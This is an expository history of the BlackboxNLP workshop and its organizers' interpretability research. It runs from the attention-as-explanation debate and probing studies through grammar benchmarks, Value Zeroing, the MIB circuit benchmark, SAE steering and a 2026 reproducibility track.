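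Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that it was a mistake to treat attention weights as explanations of a model's answers. They reasoned that if the weights explained an answer, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different answer.

They first compared the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each word's input. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated rankings, averaged only 0.37 for movie reviews. It rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately. This fits their explanation that an LSTM mixes information from the surrounding words into each word's representation, so a high weight on one word may reflect information about others.

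Next they looked for alternative weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the answer almost unchanged, and they often found some. For one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". Alternative weights emphasized "was" instead, and the network gave the review the same probability of being negative. The main exception was a test on hospital records, where a few words reliably indicated diabetes. When the network had classified a patient as diabetic, changing the weights tended to change its answer.

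Two later organizers, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the search for alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace had set the weights directly, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the weights could be one explanation of an answer without being the only one.

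They proposed four tests:

1. They gave every word the same weight, to see whether the network needed attention at all. On two sets of news texts, its score hardly changed, so they dropped these from the later tests.
2. They trained the same network from eight random starting points, to see how much the weights normally vary. For some texts they varied a lot, which made the differences that Jain and Wallace had found less surprising.
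3. They gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help.
4. They trained complete networks to give the same answers as the original but with different weights.

In the third test, the simple network scored 0.863 out of 1 on movie reviews with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the LSTM's weights. The LSTM's weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered. The fourth test produced networks with clearly different weights and equally good answers, though the differences were less extreme than Jain and Wallace had reported. When the researchers gave a set of these alternative weights to the simple network, its score on movie reviews fell to 0.700.

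The reply weakened the argument from alternative weights but did not justify returning to the old way of reading heat maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter warned researchers against treating attention as the one true account of how a network reached its answer. Like the workshop's founders, they distinguished a plausible explanation from a faithful one, which reflects what the network did. Several different explanations can be plausible, so finding a second one is evidence only against the claim that attention is faithful.

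At the 2020 workshop, a year before Bastings joined the committee, Bastings and Filippova (2020), colleagues at Google, tried to settle the matter by asking what the explanations were for. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, they observed that researchers usually wanted to know which input words mattered most to an answer, and that the intended user was usually a developer, who needs a faithful explanation. Saliency methods, a form of feature attribution, were designed for this purpose. Some use gradients, some trace the answer back through the network layer by layer, and some erase a word and measure how much the output changes.

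These methods usually account for the whole computation from the input to the answer, whereas attention weights describe one step, and information from different words may already have mixed before that step. Bastings and Filippova also pointed out that researchers sometimes judged attention by comparing it with gradients, and asked why those researchers didn't use the gradients instead. Attention takes slightly less computation, but they considered the difference too small to matter.

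The argument is convincing for this goal and this user, but it doesn't show that saliency methods are reliable. Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that erasing a word can produce a sentence unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. They also thought a list of scores for separate words could explain a complex network only in a very narrow sense. They still thought the role of attention inside a network was worth studying.

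Akula and Zhu (2022) continued the dispute in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, which asked whether attention increased people's trust in a model and their reliance on it. They considered only tasks where attention weights agreed well with other measures of importance, and concluded that even for these tasks attention could not serve as an explanation. Their study provides evidence about how useful attention is to people, but little evidence about whether it is faithful. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) predicted that researchers were unlikely to resolve the debate soon.

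### The 2022 program and the two communities

Some organizers in these years worked on other questions. Dupoux, who served in 2021, had helped Linzen develop the agreement test. Saphra, who served in 2022, studies how language models acquire linguistic structure during training, according to the biographies on the BlackboxNLP website (2022).

The 2022 call for papers reflected the disputes about probes and explanations. The organizers asked for work on probing, explanation methods such as saliency, and ways to evaluate explanations, as well as opinion pieces about the state of the field. Probes were still popular. Eight titles in the 2022 proceedings included some form of the word "probe", while one included "causal mediation analysis".

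The invited speakers came from two research communities that had developed largely separately. Voita, who was joining Facebook AI Research, belonged to the one centered on language conferences. Voita's talk compared two ways of studying how translation networks learn: looking inside them and examining only their translations. Both showed that training happened in stages, focused first on producing the target language, then on translating individual words, and then on word order.

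Catherine Olsson came from Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers had helped establish mechanistic interpretability. Olsson's subject was induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, they help the model predict B. Olsson and colleagues suspected that these heads were largely responsible for in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text. The heads developed at the point in training when this ability suddenly improved. The team had strong causal evidence for small models with only attention layers, but only correlational evidence for larger models.

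David Bau of Northeastern University talked about editing models directly. With a method called ROME, researchers can find the parameters in which a language model stores a particular fact and then change that fact. Bau described causal mediation analysis, which Vig, Belinkov and colleagues had applied to gender bias, as a key to understanding very large models.

Two of the organizers who had put this program together later wrote a history of the divide. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which researchers use the word "mechanistic":

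- In the narrow technical sense, it describes research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network.
- In the broad technical sense, it covers any study of a network's internal parts.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it refers to work by people from the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever their methods.
- In the broad cultural sense, it can mean all research on interpreting AI, and especially language models.

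The gender bias study is mechanistic by the narrow technical definition, unlike an ordinary probing study. In practice, whether work is called mechanistic often depends on whom the researcher works with.

According to their account, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in 2020 in research on computer vision at OpenAI. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits, groups of connected components that carry out a task, from saliency methods. The distinction made sense in computer vision, where saliency methods dominated. But when his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, after moving to Anthropic, they entered a field where researchers had been studying the insides of networks for years.

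The newcomers often came from outside language research, and many had taken up the subject because they worried that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some opposed publishing it because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Researchers at language conferences often didn't know about this work, and those who knew of it complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old results. In 2023, Belinkov criticized one paper for ignoring about five years of earlier research.

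In a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda traced activation patching to the paper that introduced ROME. The technique replaces part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part from another input. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out in their essay that Vig and colleagues, in their study of gender bias, and separately Atticus Geiger and colleagues had already used it on neural networks in 2020. Nanda also classified activation patching as mechanistic but ROME, which relies on it, as not mechanistic.

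The example supports their claim that the two communities' methods overlapped. Their account of the cultural differences is harder to check, because they sorted papers by the lead authors' backgrounds and connections and belong to the older community themselves. They do credit the newer community with much of the field's growth and popularity, and acknowledge that some of its members urged more contact with academic researchers.

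They also found that the two communities still had different interests. Researchers from the older one drew more on linguistics and formal language theory, while those from the newer one concentrated on circuits. Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit to language conferences, and the organizers of the 2023 workshop included some of them on a panel. Nanda conceded on the panel that the newer community was increasingly interested in academic publishing, but not yet in the specialized venues for interpreting language models.

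## The organizers of 2023 to 2026: causal analysis, speech and checks on the methods

Jaap Jumelet, Najoung Kim and Hosein Mohebbi largely continued the founders' research on grammar, generalization and speech, often with earlier organizers as co-authors. Aaron Mueller led an effort to compare interpretability methods.

### Jumelet and tests of grammar

Linguists call words such as "any" and "ever" negative polarity items because they usually occur with a negation. "He didn't buy any books" is correct, but "He did buy any books" is not. In *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, Jumelet and Hupkes (2018) examined whether an LSTM language model had learned this restriction. They used the same model as Giulianelli, Hupkes and colleagues did in their study of grammatical number.

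They collected about 112,000 sentences from Google Books in which "any" or a related word, such as "anything", followed a negation. They then removed the negation and compared the model's probabilities for the two versions. The model strongly preferred the originals, but this was weak evidence, because removing a negation usually made a sentence less probable even before the model reached "any". So they replaced "any" with "some" in the rewritten sentences. The model preferred "some" in more than 80 percent of them, which suggests that it was responding to the missing negation. Its preferences weakened with the distance between the negation and "any".

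Jumelet and Hupkes also trained a probe to predict whether each word was inside the scope of the negation, the part of the sentence where "any" can occur. The probe was correct for 89.7 percent of words and labeled every word correctly in 57 percent of sentences. A simpler probe that used only combined word vectors, without a language model, was correct for 72.5 percent of words and labeled 22 percent of sentences perfectly. The study covered only "any" and related words after four negative words, although polarity items also occur in questions and comparisons.

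In 2020 the organizers ran a "shared interpretation mission", a joint effort of the kind the founders had asked for. It produced one paper in the proceedings, *diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020), which presented a free software library that records a network's internal activity on a collection of texts and combines several methods for analyzing that activity.

Jumelet and colleagues (2025) have since extended grammar tests to 101 languages with *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, which tests agreement using more than 128,000 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. The test may be too easy to distinguish between good models. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes it as fairly simple, since models with only 125 million parameters average 95.8 percent on European languages.

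Polarity items are harder. In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested twelve multilingual models on them, using over 12,000 pairs in 33 languages. The models averaged 98.5 percent in English but 88.8 percent in Dutch. They struggled most with languages that have less training data and with pairs that could not be solved by counting short word sequences. Some of the errors may come from the test. When people checked samples in 17 languages, they said in 9.6 percent of their judgments that a pair lacked the intended contrast. The team then corrected or removed faulty pairs.

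### Kim and new combinations of familiar words

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tested whether networks can interpret new combinations of familiar words and structures. A network had to translate English sentences into logical formulas that represent who did what to whom. The training sentences deliberately left out some combinations. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects in training, as in "Emma ate the cake on the plate", but the test used them as subjects.

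Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two kinds of LSTM. The networks were right on 96 to 99 percent of new sentences of the same kinds as the training data, but on only 16 to 35 percent of sentences that filled gaps in that data. They did better on new pairings of a familiar word with a familiar structure than on new combinations of familiar structures. Kim and Linzen concluded that networks would need a stronger built-in preference for structure to do better.

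Later researchers confirmed the difficulty but disagreed about its cause. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) divides the 21 types of gap in COGS into lexical and structural ones. A network can fill the lexical gaps by learning fixed templates and inserting new words. The paper concludes that filling the structural gaps requires a system designed to build meanings from parts.

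*ReCOGS* (2023) reported that almost no models of the time made progress on the hardest types, but it also found that three incidental details of the formulas had a large effect on the scores. A network could therefore fail because of the notation even if it had worked out the meaning. All these results predate today's language models and are weak evidence about what those models can do.

### Mohebbi and context mixing

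Context mixing is the way a word's representation in a transformer takes in information from other words. Attention weights capture only part of this, because later steps in a layer can change the result. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) proposed Value Zeroing, a method that takes the whole layer into account.

Each attention head computes three lists of numbers for every word. The "query" of one word and the "key" of another determine the attention weight between them, and the "value" carries the information that passes along. To measure how much a target word depends on another word, the researchers do the following:

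1. They run the layer normally and record the target's representation at the end of it.
2. They set the other word's value to zero in every head. Its query and key stay the same, so the attention weights don't change, but the word passes on no information.
3. They run the layer again and measure how far the target's representation has moved.
4. They repeat this for every word in the sentence and scale the results to add up to 1.

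For target word $i$ and other word $j$, the score before scaling is

$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde{x}_i)$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the normal representation and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ the one without information from $j$. A score of zero means that removing the information did not change the direction of the representation.

The team tested Value Zeroing on BERT, using sentences in which one word determines the form of a missing word. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", for instance, "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". Value Zeroing gave such words a large share of the score, while raw attention weights gave them less than random scores did. The layers where Value Zeroing gave them the largest share also tended to be those where a probe could best identify grammatical number (a rank correlation of 0.65, against 0.10 for attention). This comparison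 has few data points, because BERT has only 12 layers.

The remaining test checked whether the scores were faithful to the model's decisions. The researchers erased each input word and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. These drops had a correlation of 0.26 with the Value Zeroing scores, or 0.31 after the researchers trained BERT further on the task. These were the highest correlations of any method but still low, so the evidence that Value Zeroing beats the alternatives is stronger than the evidence that it explains BERT's answers well.

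*Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) then applied the method to speech. In French, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so a speech recognition system must use another word to choose the spelling. In "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books"), that word is "les". The team selected 1,000 such recordings that five models had all transcribed correctly. A spoken word takes up about 19 short segments of audio on average, so they removed all the segments of a word at once.

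Two of the models have only an encoder, which processes the sound. In these, words like "les" contributed directly to the representation of the ambiguous word. In one, this happened mainly in the middle layers, while a version of that model with random weights had low, uniform scores in all layers. The other three models, from OpenAI's Whisper family, also have a decoder, which writes the transcript word by word. Their encoders made little use of the spoken "les", and the decoder relied on the "les" it had already written. The study covers only correct transcriptions, so it can't show whether the models make mistakes when this process fails.

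### Mueller and a benchmark for interpretability

By 2025 researchers had many methods for finding the parts of a network behind a behavior, but they usually tested each on their own choice of tasks and measures. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), including Arad, Tutek, Wiegreffe and Belinkov, created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare the methods. It has one track for locating circuits and another for locating causal variables. The tasks are arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

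To test a circuit, the researchers keep its components and connections as they are and give everything outside it the state it would have for an altered input with a different answer. If the circuit does the work, the network should still give the original answer. They measure this as faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the network favors the original answer over the altered one, and "empty" means that every component is in its altered state. As an invented example, suppose that $m$ is 5 for the full network, 1 for the empty circuit and 4 for the circuit being tested. Then $f = (4 - 1)/(5 - 1) = 0.75$, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the behavior.

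A larger circuit will usually recover more, so the benchmark scores each method on circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network upward. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the network, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a method finds components that help the network answer correctly. It can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that make the full network's answers worse. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at 0, when the circuit behaves exactly like the full network, including its weaknesses.

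The method that did best on average estimates the effect of each connection from gradients. It often did better than changing each connection separately and measuring the exact effect. This may be because the effects of changing single connections do not predict the effect of changing many together, a problem Vig and colleagues had found with neurons in 2020.

The other track tests whether a network uses a particular intermediate step. To add 17 and 25, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. If a researcher claims to have found where a network stores this carried digit, the benchmark replaces the value stored there with the value from 30 + 47, where the carried digit is zero. If the claim is right, the network should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of examples in which the answer changes as predicted.

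Many of the methods in this track first convert a representation into features meant to be easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the representation as a few active features out of thousands. SAEs learn their features without being given the variable the researcher is looking for, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) learns features specifically for that variable. In a test on the position of the right answer in science questions, DAS scored 74 percent on Llama 3.1, averaged over the model's layers. Unconverted neurons scored 69 percent and SAE features 55 percent. Mueller and colleagues concluded that SAE features were no better than neurons for this purpose.

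### The 2025 shared task

The organizers turned the benchmark into a competition for the 2025 workshop. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two for finding causal variables (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

Mondorf and colleagues combined the scores of several existing methods. Nikankin and colleagues, including the organizers Arad and Belinkov, discarded connections that helped in some samples of the data and hurt in others. Brunello and colleagues scored entire paths through the network instead of single connections. The organizers of BlackboxNLP required every ranked entry to cover at least the three combinations of model and task that needed the least compute. The table gives the CPR scores for these three combinations, where higher is better.

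| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effect of each connection | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Best gradient method on average | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Mondorf and colleagues (all methods combined) | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Brunello and colleagues | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The combined method had the best CPR on all three, though only narrowly on multiple choice. Nikankin and colleagues did especially well on CMD, so which method is best depends on the measure. Their method was less dependable on a larger model. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the gradient method. Mondorf and colleagues submitted results only for the three required combinations, and nobody compared how much computation the methods needed.

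In the other track, Hirlimann and colleagues extended DAS with nonlinear functions. For Llama 3.1, the score for locating a city's country rose from 58 to 70 percent, but the score for the carried digit barely changed, from 54 to 53 percent. Arad and colleagues warned that a flexible method can itself learn a variable that the network doesn't use. Probes have the same problem. The organizers asked for further controls before anyone treats the gains as discoveries about the network.

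### Choosing features for steering

SAEs looked more useful in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), by three of the organizers, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov. Steering means changing a model's internal state to push its text toward a concept, for instance by amplifying an SAE feature. Researchers usually chose features by looking at the words that activate them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued that this method often selects the wrong features, because a feature can recognize a concept in the input without having much effect on the output.

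They gave two examples from Google's language model Gemma 2. One feature responded to the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature promoted words for hair, and at the right strength it led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

To find features of the second kind, they listed the 20 words that each feature most directly promotes. They then amplified the feature while the model continued a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". For the listed word that ranked highest among the model's predictions, they computed

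$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the word's rank, $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary and $p$ the word's probability. The output score is the increase in $P$ when they amplify the feature. High output scores occurred mainly in later layers, while features in early layers mostly reflected the input. Few features did both.

Keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled the number of listed words in the generated text. This result is partly circular, since the same list is used to define the output score and to measure success. AxBench, a benchmark from other researchers, is a better test. On one layer of Gemma 2, the filter raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546, close to the 0.602 of LoRA, a method that needs labeled examples. On a later layer, the score rose only from 0.387 to 0.470. The team claims a two- to threefold improvement, which fits a comparison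 with the lower SAE scores reported in the AxBench paper but not with the team's own unfiltered results.

Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.075, about twice the best SAE result. The study shows that poor feature selection had made SAEs look worse than they were, but it gives little reason to prefer them when a prompt is enough. Feature selection remains an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the features with the highest statistical scores is still not the best choice.

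The other recent organizers also work on explanations and how to evaluate them. Hanjie Chen has developed text classifiers that are easier to interpret and ways to evaluate explanations written in ordinary language. Gabriele Sarti and Nils Feldhus helped create Inseq, a software toolkit for feature attribution in models that generate text. Martin Tutek has studied whether the reasoning a language model writes out reflects how it reaches its answer.

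### The 2026 reproducibility track

For 2026, the organizers of BlackboxNLP added a special track for papers of up to six pages that repeat established interpretability studies. Their reasons were that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and that some well-known findings may hold only for particular datasets or models. They also noted that work that checks for these problems is hard to publish.

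The organizers of BlackboxNLP (2026) listed probes, feature attribution, SAEs and causal analysis as methods they had in mind when they announced a related Reproducibility Challenge. They added that probes may rely on clues in the text itself, that SAEs make troubling errors when they reconstruct a representation, and that activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's internal state, are difficult to use.

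Their main source for the problem of random networks was *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found apparent responses in its brain because the scientists had run many statistical tests without correcting for chance results.

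Méloux and colleagues drew on other researchers' work for most of their examples, including SAEs that found seemingly interpretable features in random transformers. Their own experiments concerned probes. They trained probes on a normal network and on 100 copies with random weights, then calculated

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{100 + 1}$$

A small value means that random weights rarely do as well as the trained ones. When the probes classified movie reviews as positive or negative, every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and remains after they pass through random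 layers. Zhang and Bowman saw a similar effect with an untrained LSTM in 2018.

The third experiment was more favorable to probing. The researchers used Pythia, a small language model, to predict the coordinates of places from their names. For comparison, they randomized the model's layers but kept its word vectors. The word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 percent. The final trained layers explained clearly more, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what its word vectors contained.

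Méloux and colleagues think the deeper problem is that several explanations can fit a network equally well, which comparison with random networks does not solve. They illustrate it with a tiny network that copies a yes-or-no input to two components, A and B, and outputs "yes" if either of them is "yes". A circuit with only A reproduces the network's answers perfectly, and so does one with only B, so faithfulness alone can't show which is right. But if a researcher sets A to "yes" when the input is "no", the network outputs "yes", while the circuit with only B still predicts "no". The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the one that contains both. In a large network, it is much harder to know which interventions will separate the candidates.

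The organizers asked entrants to the special track to use controls such as random baselines, report the size of effects, and test whether findings hold for other datasets and models. Participants in the challenge could also strengthen the baselines of a published study, remove parts of its method to see which ones mattered, or have people judge whether its explanations were useful. The organizers welcomed negative results but said they aimed to build on earlier work, not to discredit it. They cited the study of SAE steering as an example of how more careful methods can rescue a technique after disappointing results.
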